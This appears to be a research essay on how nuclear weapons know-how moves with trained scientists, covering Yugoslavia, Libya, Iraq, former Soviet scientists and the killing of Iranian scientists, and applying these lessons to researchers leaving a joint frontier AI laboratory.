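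These restraints hardly affect a physicist who has gone home after training abroad. GAO found in 1979 that 190 American colleges and universities offered more than 3,000 courses in nuclear science and engineering, but the government had no system for noticing if a country was sending unusually many students to learn weapons-relevant skills. So training might contribute to proliferation even if nuclear power is as harmless as Miller's figures suggest.

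### Yugoslavia: 440 scientists trained abroad and no bomb

Yugoslavia followed Carrigan's pattern and never came close to a bomb. Hymans studied its programme through archives and interviews with former staff. By 1950 it had three nuclear institutes, whose directors had studied or worked in Paris, Berlin and Leipzig. During the 1950s 440 Yugoslav scientists went abroad for specialised training, and most of them came home. The Soviet Union and the United States supplied reactors, and Norwegian engineers taught reprocessing. In 1966 the staff of the largest institute, at Vinča near Belgrade, extracted their first small quantities of plutonium.

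In 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, President Tito told Yugoslavia's military and scientific leaders to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, acting director of the institute in Zagreb, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. Less than a month later, he left for a research stay he had already arranged at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress by the time Tito died in 1980.

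Hymans argues that international contacts weakened the programme by giving its best scientists alternatives. He borrows three terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that a dissatisfied member of an organisation can stay loyal, complain (voice) or leave (exit). Secret weapons work keeps scientists from publishing, which harms their international reputation, so those who have such a reputation have more to lose by staying loyal. Foreign friends make complaining safer, and a foreign job offer makes leaving easier.

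Many Yugoslav scientists did leave. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led one of the three institutes in the programme's first decade had resigned, and four had left the country. Anton Peterlin, who founded the institute in Ljubljana, lost a political fight and used his foreign contacts to find posts in Germany and the United States. His successor, a strict disciplinarian who was not a scientist, drove out more of the staff.

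Ivan Supek, the first director of the Zagreb institute, stayed and objected to importing the Soviet reactors. He used his international fame to make it hard for the head of the secret police, who also ran the nuclear commission, to get rid of him. In 1955 the government ordered Supek's institute to design a reactor that could have produced plutonium, but the work made little progress.

A trainee's research topic can be a misleading guide to their later work. While working in Norway from 1952 to 1954, Dragoslav Popović published a measurement on uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret. He then went home to Vinča. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, responsible for checking that countries did not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, even though his early career closely resembled the danger Carrigan describes.

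Yugoslavia also gained less than the number of returning scientists suggests. According to Hymans, many returned simply because they were not good enough to get a job in the West. The physicist Črtomir Zupančič joked that the government should have let returning scientists work as scientists only if they had a job offer from a respectable foreign institution.

Hymans considers bad management the main cause of Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb. He thinks that international contacts sped up the failure, but does not claim that the country would have succeeded without foreign help. Even the smaller effect is hard to establish, because the largest wave of departures came after the government opened the borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. By 1968 a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad, but many of them may have left a programme that had already failed.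 Western companies were also recruiting Yugoslav metallurgists, a third of whom worked abroad by 1970, and did not need a nuclear cooperation agreement to find them.

Hymans suggests that emigration does the most harm to small, badly run programmes, whereas countries as large as China and India can withstand losing some scientists. He also proposes testing whether Soviet training caused less emigration than Western training. China and North Korea would fit this idea, because both governments could call their scientists home from Dubna, and the scientists were less tempted to stay in the Soviet Union than they would have been in the West. For a country whose students went to the United States, training could have been a net gain or a net loss.

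### Did the training or the wish for a bomb come first?

Even a reliable link between training and weapons would not show that the training caused them, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to send students abroad. China's leaders approved their weapons programme in January 1955, months before Qian Sanqiang's group went to the Soviet Union to train. Five countries on Miller's list began building power reactors only after starting a weapons programme: France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan.

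To reduce this problem, Miller checked whether countries with a reactor in one year started a weapons programme in the next. A one-year gap is short for a study of training. A government that already wanted a bomb could send students abroad and wait a decade before taking any step that researchers would recognise as a weapons programme, so the training would appear to come first in the data. GAO concluded in 1979 that there was no way to find out the true intentions of the trainees or their governments.

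Training could also create demand for a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a country's nuclear establishment may push for weapons because they would bring it money and prestige. Homi Bhabha, who argued for an Indian deterrent after China's first test, fits this description, but he had taken his doctorate long before Atoms for Peace. Foreign training can evidently produce opponents of a bomb too. In Yugoslavia, some of the best-connected scientists pushed against nuclear weapons. Stevan Dedijer, a Princeton graduate who had been Vinča's top administrator, attacked the nuclear weapons ambitions of developing countries in an American journal in 1958.

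Fuhrmann's finding that cooperation has a stronger effect in threatened countries is perhaps the best clue to why cooperation is linked to weapons programmes. If cooperation itself made governments want a bomb, it should do so in safe countries too. The finding suggests that cooperation mostly makes a bomb easier to build for governments that already have a reason to want one. But a threatened government is also more likely to seek nuclear cooperation with weapons in mind, which would produce the same pattern.

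Following individual trainees would be more informative than counting agreements or reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission once tracked its foreign students' careers to find out whether they were using their new skills, and in 1960 it reported that many held leading positions in nuclear programmes, universities and industry in their home countries. The practice had lapsed by 1979. In 2007, Carrigan proposed that member states give the IAEA more information about who goes where to train and what they work on, which would also give researchers a better way to measure training.

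## When equipment and people were separated: Iraq, Libya, the former Soviet Union and Iran, 1981–2026

Most countries acquired trained people and equipment at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Iraq, Libya, the former Soviet Union and Iran each lost one but kept at least part of the other.

| | Equipment | People | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Bought abroad, much of it incomplete | Few who could use it | Early 1980s–2003 |
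| Iraq | Inspectors destroyed it | Most stayed at first | 1991–2003 |
| Former Soviet Union | Still in place | Thousands lost most of their income | From 1991 |
| Iran | Israel and the United States bombed it | Israel killed about twenty senior scientists | From June 2025 |

### Libya: centrifuges without engineers

Libya started with a working reactor and some trained staff. The Soviet Union agreed in 1977 to build Libya a research centre at Tajura, near Tripoli. Its reactor started up in 1981, and Soviet contracts over the next two years covered training, operation and maintenance. Even so, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, found that a lack of nuclear expertise had kept the centre from working at full capacity.

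The fullest account of Libya's secret programme is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which draws on inspections, interviews and payment records. Libya never used much of what it bought in the 1980s. In 1982 it acquired a Belgian design for a uranium processing plant but did not build the plant. In 1986 it obtained a portable plant from a Japanese company, and its staff assembled part of it but never ran it. A foreign expert spent about ten years helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they still had no working machine when the expert left in 1992.

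In January 1984 A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. The Libyan official who met him thought it required more science and industry than the country had, and Libya declined. Around 1990 Libya bought information from Khan's network and felt it had overpaid. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, but its engineers did not successfully test one until about October 2000. They then began linking centrifuges into groups, but had not finished any by April 2002, when the government moved the equipment for security reasons.

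Meanwhile Libya had ordered a workshop of precision machine tools and 5,000 centrifuges of a newer type, and it later doubled the centrifuge order. Centrifuge parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. Around the end of 2001 the network also supplied documents on designing and making a weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had worked from them, and concluded that the country could not design or make a weapon's components.

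Libya had not enriched any uranium when it announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up the programme. British, American and IAEA officials took away 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes) of documents and components for Libya's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another. The programme's last head and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both said that Libya had been five years from a bomb, which Braut-Hegghammer calls clearly unrealistic. The two men may have been exaggerating what Libya had given up. But if they believed it, Libya lacked people who could tell its leaders how badly the work was going, as well as people who could build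 centrifuges.

According to a seminar report by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, almost every Libyan initiative stalled, mainly because the country struggled to find staff. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons plant that Khan had apparently promised. Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. If the plant had arrived, Libya would have depended on the supplier for every skill needed to run it.

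The large order is weak evidence for this view, because no engineer could have run centrifuges that lacked their rotating parts. The 20 assembled machines are better evidence, because Libya had them for about three years before it got one to work.

Libya's small success with plutonium also suggests that people mattered. Between 1984 and 1990 its staff irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the Tajura reactor, processed some of them and separated a small amount of plutonium, too little to be useful for a bomb. Libya's own staff got further in this work than in any other part of the programme, and it was the only part for which Libya had bought training and maintenance along with the reactor.

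### Iraq on the eve of the 1991 war

In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it started up. The raid left Iraq's scientists alive, and the government put many of them to work on enriching uranium in secret. One of their methods used calutrons, machines that E. O. Lawrence had developed for the Manhattan Project and the United States had long since abandoned. Dennis thinks Western intelligence agencies misread the programme because they did not know how skilled the Iraqis were. The agencies expected Iraq to start from the point other countries had reached rather than repeat work from the 1940s.

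Experts disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi stressed its shortage of skilled people. Braut-Hegghammer, who had access to much more evidence, wrote in War on the Rocks that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dennis takes a middle position. He thinks Iraq could eventually have built a bomb, but that calutrons enriched uranium too slowly for it to build many.

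These views can be reconciled. A programme can be short of skilled people in 1991 and still have enough by 1996, because its staff learn as they work. On this reading, the shortage would have been a "show slower", in Dennis's phrase. It would have delayed the programme by several years, and Iraq turned out not to have that much time.

Iraq and Libya both had oil money, foreign suppliers and a dictator who wanted a bomb, yet Iraq got much further. It had more trained scientists, some of whom had studied abroad, but it also had more industry and a much larger population. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer emphasises institutions, arguing that dictators in weak states tend to fail because they cannot manage a nuclear programme, even with a lot of foreign help. Libya might therefore have failed even if it had hired a few hundred physicists, because it would still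 have had to organise their work.

### Iraq after 1991: scientists without a programme

After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors found and demolished the programme's main buildings and equipment, and by early 1994 they had sent the last of Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel abroad. Most of the scientists remained in Iraq, and many moved to other state jobs, such as repairing bombed power stations.

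Some documents survived too. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on centrifuges, buried drawings and sample parts in his garden and handed them to the Americans in 2003. He told the story in *The Bomb in My Garden*. Iraq therefore kept explicit knowledge and the people who had once put it into practice, but lost the workshops, material and organisation.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had declined ever since. Saddam Hussein's government had valued the scientists and tried to preserve some of their skill, and a few projects at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission could have been useful to a new programme, but the investigators judged that the expertise had still decayed.

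The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, had given the Security Council some of the reasons in March 2003, shortly before the invasion. Capacity had deteriorated badly at most of the industrial sites his inspectors visited. The foreign companies that had helped in the 1980s had left, as had many skilled Iraqis, and nobody had maintained the complicated equipment properly.

This is the best evidence that a country can lose nuclear skill within twelve years, but it is a judgement about a workforce, and nobody tested it by asking Obeidi's old team to build another centrifuge. The scientists also had good reason to play down their remaining abilities to an occupying army. The twelve years were unusually harsh, with sanctions, poverty and (until the end of 1998) inspectors who could turn up at any workshop. A richer country that let its scientists keep doing related work might have lost much less.

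### Former Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, the salaries of thousands of weapons scientists came late or were nearly worthless. American officials feared that some would sell their skills to governments that wanted a bomb. Their main response was the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators behind it, and a group of related schemes. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, describes the aim as giving scientists somewhere else to use their expertise, since nobody could make them forget it.

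In 1992 the United States and its partners founded the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Other schemes gave grants to senior scientists, tried to open up Russia's closed nuclear cities, and matched Russian researchers with Western companies. The results were modest, and by 2007, according to Carrigan, re-employment had progressed slowly for fifteen years.

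The expected exodus did not happen, though. Many Soviet scientists left, but they went to Western countries, even though North Korea, Pakistan and Libya were all working on nuclear weapons at the time and presumably needed staff. The IAEA found no work on weapon design in Libya, so if Gaddafi's officials tried to hire Soviet designers, they got no design work from it.

It is hard to know how much the payments did to keep scientists at home. The programme had re-employed few people, so it is unlikely to have been the only reason the rest stayed. Russia's security services watched people with secret knowledge, and few physicists probably wanted to move their families to Pyongyang. Governments seeking a bomb may also have had little interest in hiring foreigners, as Carrigan argues.

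The best evidence for the payments comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing, though they may have had better prospects to begin with. Saying one would consider such work is also very different from moving abroad to do it. Still, a fifth is a large share, which suggests that the original fear had some basis.

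The payments may also have helped Russia's weapons institutes keep their skills. In 2007 the US Congress's auditors examined one of the schemes and found that more than half of the people it paid had never claimed experience with weapons. Russian institutes had used some of the American money to attract younger scientists.

The expected exodus of Soviet weapons scientists did not happen, but Vyacheslav Danilenko may be an exception. He had worked at a Soviet weapons laboratory and spent time in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Dennis, relying on an IAEA report of November 2011 and commentary on it, writes that Iran brought him in to teach the manufacture of specialised electronics for detonators. American programmes for weapons scientists had apparently not reached him.

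Danilenko told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist. He specialised in using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds, and Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, and others thought this could explain his stay in Iran. The IAEA's report acknowledged that making diamonds was the stated purpose.

Both descriptions of Danilenko's work could be true, since a course on diamonds could have taught Iranian engineers something useful for a bomb whether or not he meant it to. The dispute is unlikely to be settled without a record of what he taught, but even the most damning version involves only one man.

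Many more Iranians learned nuclear skills in Russia than from Russians who had moved to Iran. Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia had openly trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites as part of civil cooperation. They would have gained general nuclear skills there, whereas officials had feared the sale of weapon-specific knowledge.

### The killing of Iranian scientists, 2010–2025

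Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers in Tehran, three with bombs and one with a gun. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, survived a car bomb and went on to run Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. Iran more than doubled its number of installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013.

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist and officer whom Israel considered the head of Iran's weapons work, was shot dead on 27 November 2020. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges, and restrict IAEA monitoring if sanctions were not lifted. Agahi cites this as a sign that killing individuals does not eliminate a country's nuclear knowledge.

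The conclusion may well be right, but enrichment is a poor test of it. The law shows what Iran's politicians wanted, and thousands of people who had never depended on Fakhrizadeh could run the centrifuges. His death would have affected secret weapons research, which outsiders could not see.

In June 2025 Israel attacked on a larger scale, killing nine senior scientists in the opening strikes of a twelve-day war. The IDF (2025), Israel's armed forces, described them as "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that the nine were among Iran's ten most senior nuclear scientists, that Israel struck them in their homes as they slept, and that it killed the tenth a few hours later. Abbasi-Davani died in these attacks. Al Majalla counts at least 14 scientists killed during the war, while the Institute for Science and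 International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts almost 20.

Israeli and American aircraft also hit the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA reported extensive damage and withdrew its inspectors because the attacks had made their work unsafe.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Strikes in the first hour killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's leader since 1989. On 15 June Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the fighting (AFP, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026), but American strikes later resumed (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran military death toll rises to 13 after US strikes*).

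Israel continued to kill scientists. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announcing two more deaths in March, and reports that he had claimed another on 12 March. On 9 July he put the number of Iranian nuclear experts killed over the past year at 20, according to ifeng's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. If almost 20 died in June 2025 alone, the total by July 2026 should have been higher, unless Netanyahu was using a narrower definition or rounding.

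The bombing also hit places that train scientists. An official at Iran's science ministry said the 2026 attacks had damaged 44 scientific and higher education centres and caused losses of about $1.9 billion, according to PressTV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster, and the ministry had reason to exaggerate the damage. But if the count is roughly right, the damage may matter more in the long run than the deaths of senior scientists, because universities train their successors.

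On 27 October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged sites. WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) also reports that inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stockpile since the 2025 attacks. By the agency's figures, Iran holds 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

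The lack of repairs is weak evidence about the skill of Iran's engineers. They may be unable to rebuild, or they may see no point in rebuilding a plant that aircraft can soon bomb again. Satellite images from November 2025 showed tunnelling at a mountain near Natanz, which suggests that at least some of the effort had moved underground.

### How much know-how survives in Iran

The Institute for Science and International Security assessed that the killings had deprived Iran's weapons programme of "its most capable and experienced personnel", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different*. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that the deaths would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild.

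Other experts replied that Iran has more scientists who can do the work, though replacing the most experienced will take time. Agahi agrees, and adds that the scientists who were killed had already taught others. Grossi said in March 2026 that he did not believe the war could entirely eliminate the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). Iran's delegation told the IAEA's board in September that no amount of force could destroy its capabilities, according to PressTV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026).

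Both governments would say these things whatever the facts were, because Israel wants the killings to look effective and Iran wants them to look futile. Nearly all the independent experts expect a delay and hardly any think the knowledge has been lost, so they differ less than the quotations suggest. Nobody outside Iran seems able to say whether the delay is six months or five years.

The effect of the killings probably differs between enrichment and weapon design. Enrichment employed a large workforce, so killing 20 people can have removed only a small part of its skill. Weapon design needs far fewer people, and Israel targeted them. Iran already has material close to weapons grade, if it can still reach it, so the loss of designers could delay the whole programme.

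However, Israel chose its targets partly by rank. Senior scientists may have spent years managing other people while younger engineers did the calculations and experiments. A programme also needs machinists and assembly workers, who are seldom targeted.

### Legal and moral objections to killing scientists

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. According to guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, scientists and weapons experts who design weapons in a laboratory do not normally meet that test. The guidance also records that some of the lawyers consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

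Some of the Iranians may have been military officers, as Fakhrizadeh was, and an attacker may lawfully target members of the armed forces during a war. But the attacks of 2010–2012 and 2020 took place when there was no open war. In that situation, human rights law allows a state to kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. It is very hard to argue that someone who might help build a bomb in a few years poses such a threat.

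The attacks also killed people who had nothing to do with the programme. Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, has collected reports that a strike on 13 June 2025 killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who led a group working on explosives. Later in the war, a second strike killed Saber at his father-in-law's house in northern Iran. A local official quoted in another Airwars entry said the second strike destroyed four homes, killed nine people and injured 33.

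Israel's defenders would answer that a few deaths are justified if they prevent a nuclear attack that could kill hundreds of thousands. This argument depends heavily on how long the scientists' skills take to replace. An attacker has to weigh harm to civilians against the military advantage it expects, and that advantage is small if younger colleagues can take over within a year or two. It is therefore difficult to argue both that the killings were justified and that nuclear knowledge is indestructible.

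### How long skill lasts without a programme

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Fakhrizadeh kept many of the staff together in a series of defence research bodies, where they could work on related problems in physics and explosives. Israel still considered these people dangerous enough to kill more than twenty years after the halt.

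Iraqi scientists' skills declined seriously in twelve years. If Israel's view of the Iranians was correct, what scientists do in the intervening years matters more than how many years pass. Iraq's scientists scattered into other jobs or left the country, while Iran's stayed in one organisation with salaries, colleagues and work close to what they had done before. Russia's institutes also stayed open through the worst of the 1990s, so their scientists lost income but kept their laboratories. Libya's case doesn't help answer this question, because the country had so little skill to lose.

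By December 2026 Iran had been without its main enrichment plants for eighteen months, a short time compared with either of the earlier interruptions. Most of the people who ran the plants are presumably alive and will probably remember how to run them for some years. The weapon designers are harder to judge, because this time Iran has lost many of the people who held the group together after 2003.

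## What know-how leaves a frontier AI laboratory with its researchers, 2025–2026

Iraq's nuclear scientists lost much of their skill during twelve years without a programme. Some of what an AI researcher knows may be out of date within a year, even if the researcher never stops working. The nuclear cases are therefore an uncertain guide to a joint AI laboratory, because its staff would go home with knowledge that goes out of date much faster than knowledge of plutonium chemistry.

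### Laboratories modelled on CERN

Plans for a joint AI laboratory often take CERN as their model, as the Soviet Union did for JINR. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory for the EU and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. More countries could join later in tiers, which would let the laboratory grow without sharing its most sensitive technology with every member. Some teams would work in-house, which Petropoulos and colleagues think helps both security and the exchange of ideas. These two aims may conflict when staff leave, because people pass on the most skill when they work side by side, and those who leave take it with them.

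*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider partnership of countries that have strong AI research but cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. They would pool their chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than those two, and the partnership would try to "call home" many of them. The figure is generous, because it would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and because a high citation count does not mean that someone has recently trained a large model.

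Both plans treat the spread of skill as a benefit. Abecassis and colleagues expect "CERN-like spillovers" into members' industries even if the partnership never catches up with the leading companies, and they want members to share the industrial secrets they develop together. Their plan also relies on researchers bringing know-how out of American companies. A country that joined would be hoping for the same spread of skill that Carrigan warned about in nuclear research.

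### Chips, weights, records and skill

The help that nuclear suppliers gave has rough counterparts in AI, including compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Can a researcher leave with it? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fissile material and reactors | No | Newer chips overtake it, but it keeps working |
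| Model weights and code | A finished plant, if anyone could copy one | Only by copying files | Better models overtake it, often within a year |
| Papers and records | Blueprints and data tables | Files by copying; the main points from memory | Some results last for years, others for months |
| Skill | Skill | Yes | Slowly, if the researcher keeps practising |

A model's weights have no real nuclear counterpart. North Korea could not copy the Soviet reactor at Yongbyon, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Someone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how to train one, which is an almost complete form of black-boxing. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so a laboratory can protect its weights by controlling its computers, but this does not stop a researcher from leaving with ideas.

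Some of those ideas are explicit knowledge that companies keep secret. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets more than patents to avoid revealing technical details. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

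If Anthropic was right about the risk, a report could contain much of what rivals lack. The evaluators learned it in 11 weeks, without full access to the company's systems. Someone who had worked there for several years could remember much more, as the British veterans of Los Alamos did when they wrote their manual. But companies have reasons to redact more than necessary, so the redactions do not show how much time a rival would have saved.

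### What is hard to write down about training a model

To train a large model, researchers choose the data and settings, then run a program on thousands of chips for weeks or months while it adjusts the model's weights. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run in 2025 at about $480 million, not counting staff. No laboratory can afford to try every idea at that scale, so researchers test ideas on small models and then have to judge which will still help in a large one. They can use published formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's error falls as it grows, but not to predict which promising techniques will stop working. This judgement resembles a weapon designer's feel for which small changes matter.

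Researchers also have to diagnose training runs that go wrong. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) describe training a very large language model at Google whose error suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the team restarted training from a point shortly before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the same data caused no trouble when the team started from a different point, so the data alone could not explain the jumps. Like some of the laboratories in Collins's study of lasers, the team had a working method but no full explanation for it. But once the team had published the remedy, anyone could copy it.

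Software has taken over some of this work. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures forced Meta's staff to restart a training run by hand at least 35 times in two months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a later run on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. Most of the unexpected stops came from faulty hardware, which software can detect more easily than it can tell whether a model is learning the right things.

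A researcher can remember roughly how much computer code or mathematics went into a successful model's training data, and may have a good sense of which sources to throw out. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most of the data is public, but that the most expensive kind, which experts write or label by hand, usually belongs to the companies that paid for it. A researcher who goes home would know what data to commission but would still need the money to pay for it.

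There is less evidence for tacit knowledge in AI than in lasers or bombs. Nobody seems to have done a study like Collins's for AI, finding every laboratory that tried to build a model and asking who had taught its staff.

### Laboratories that gained people

The founding of Anthropic comes closest to such a test. A group of OpenAI researchers, including leading authors on the GPT-3 paper, left and set up the company in 2021. They had to train their own models from scratch, and released the first version of Claude to the public in March 2023. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 models from the two companies tied for first place on an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

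So a group with experience can rebuild a capability without taking the product along. The founders resembled the British team from Los Alamos, but unlike that team they had worked on the whole process, and they could rent chips, whereas Britain had to produce its own plutonium. They also had investors and had already published some of their most important findings while at OpenAI. Their success doesn't show how much a single researcher could have achieved by leaving alone, though Collins's view that some skill belongs to a community suggests much less.

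In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed the impression this gave. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta had plenty of chips and data but had fallen behind partly because it had too few leading researchers. The offers show that Meta believed this too. They are weaker evidence of what the recruits knew, because a company may also pay to weaken a competitor or to attract other recruits.

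Criminal cases tend to involve documents. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding had uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Such cases probably make documents look more important than they are, because prosecutors can show a jury the record of an upload, while an engineer who takes only better judgement to a rival has usually committed no crime.

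### Laboratories that did without them

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote the company's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

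DeepSeek's mix of staff therefore resembles that of the team behind China's hydrogen bomb. The minority with American experience could have taught the others. But their American posts were mostly academic, so they could have brought back little direct experience of training models at OpenAI or Google.

The timing also suggests that DeepSeek did not need someone from an American company to teach it. It had already published a suitable training method in February 2024. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model that September, it did not explain in detail how it had trained the model, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, as they had known after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its weights and a paper on how it had made them, which gave other laboratories more than most departing employees could.

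Many capabilities become public fairly quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, models that run on a single consumer chip trail the best available by a year or less. The gap depends on what one measures. Abecassis and colleagues mention a lag of only three months for certain capabilities and more than six months for open models in general.

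Laboratories can also learn from a rival's product through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nuclear programmes had no comparable way to learn from a rival's finished weapon.

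Distillation transfers a model's capabilities without revealing how its makers trained it. A laboratory that depends on it may therefore catch up quickly but still have trouble going further alone.

### Six months after leaving

Suppose a researcher leaves a joint laboratory knowing how to halve the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a test. The researcher's home government spends $1 million a year running models of that quality. When the researcher returns, the method would save the government $500,000 a year.

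In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the cost drops by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13) in six months. The same work then costs about $277,000 a year, and the method saves $139,000. After a year the work costs $77,000 and the method saves about $38,000. These savings assume that the method still works on the newer models and that other companies haven't found it. If they have, their prices already reflect it, and the researcher's knowledge of it saves nothing.

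Other estimates give different speeds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls in the cost of a correct answer by a factor of 3.23 on one mathematics test and 24.5 on another.

| Fall in cost over a year | Fall over six months | Cost after six months of work that now costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 1.8-fold | $556,000 |
| 13-fold | 3.6-fold | $277,000 |
| 24.5-fold | 4.9-fold | $202,000 |

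These are all costs of using models. They don't measure the cost of training one, which has been rising at the frontier, or how fast a researcher's knowledge goes out of date. The price of using a model would fall somewhat even if nobody discovered a better method, because chips improve and companies cut their profit margins.

The example also covers only one kind of knowledge. A researcher who judges small experiments well can apply that skill to next year's models, and it may become more valuable as training runs grow more expensive. Zhou Guangzhao's most useful skill when he returned from Dubna was of this general sort.

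Falling prices do little to help a government that nobody will sell to, unless it can run an open-weight model. If it needs a capability that no open model has, six-month-old knowledge of how to train a model with that capability could still be very valuable. A delay before researchers take up work at home would therefore reduce the value of their knowledge most for countries that already have good access to AI, probably the countries that worry the laboratory least.

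### Whether skill is moving from people into models

Laboratories now hand much of the work to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes regular sessions that several teams used to hold to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions, as agents took over the kind of troubleshooting help that Collins's laser builders had to get from other people.

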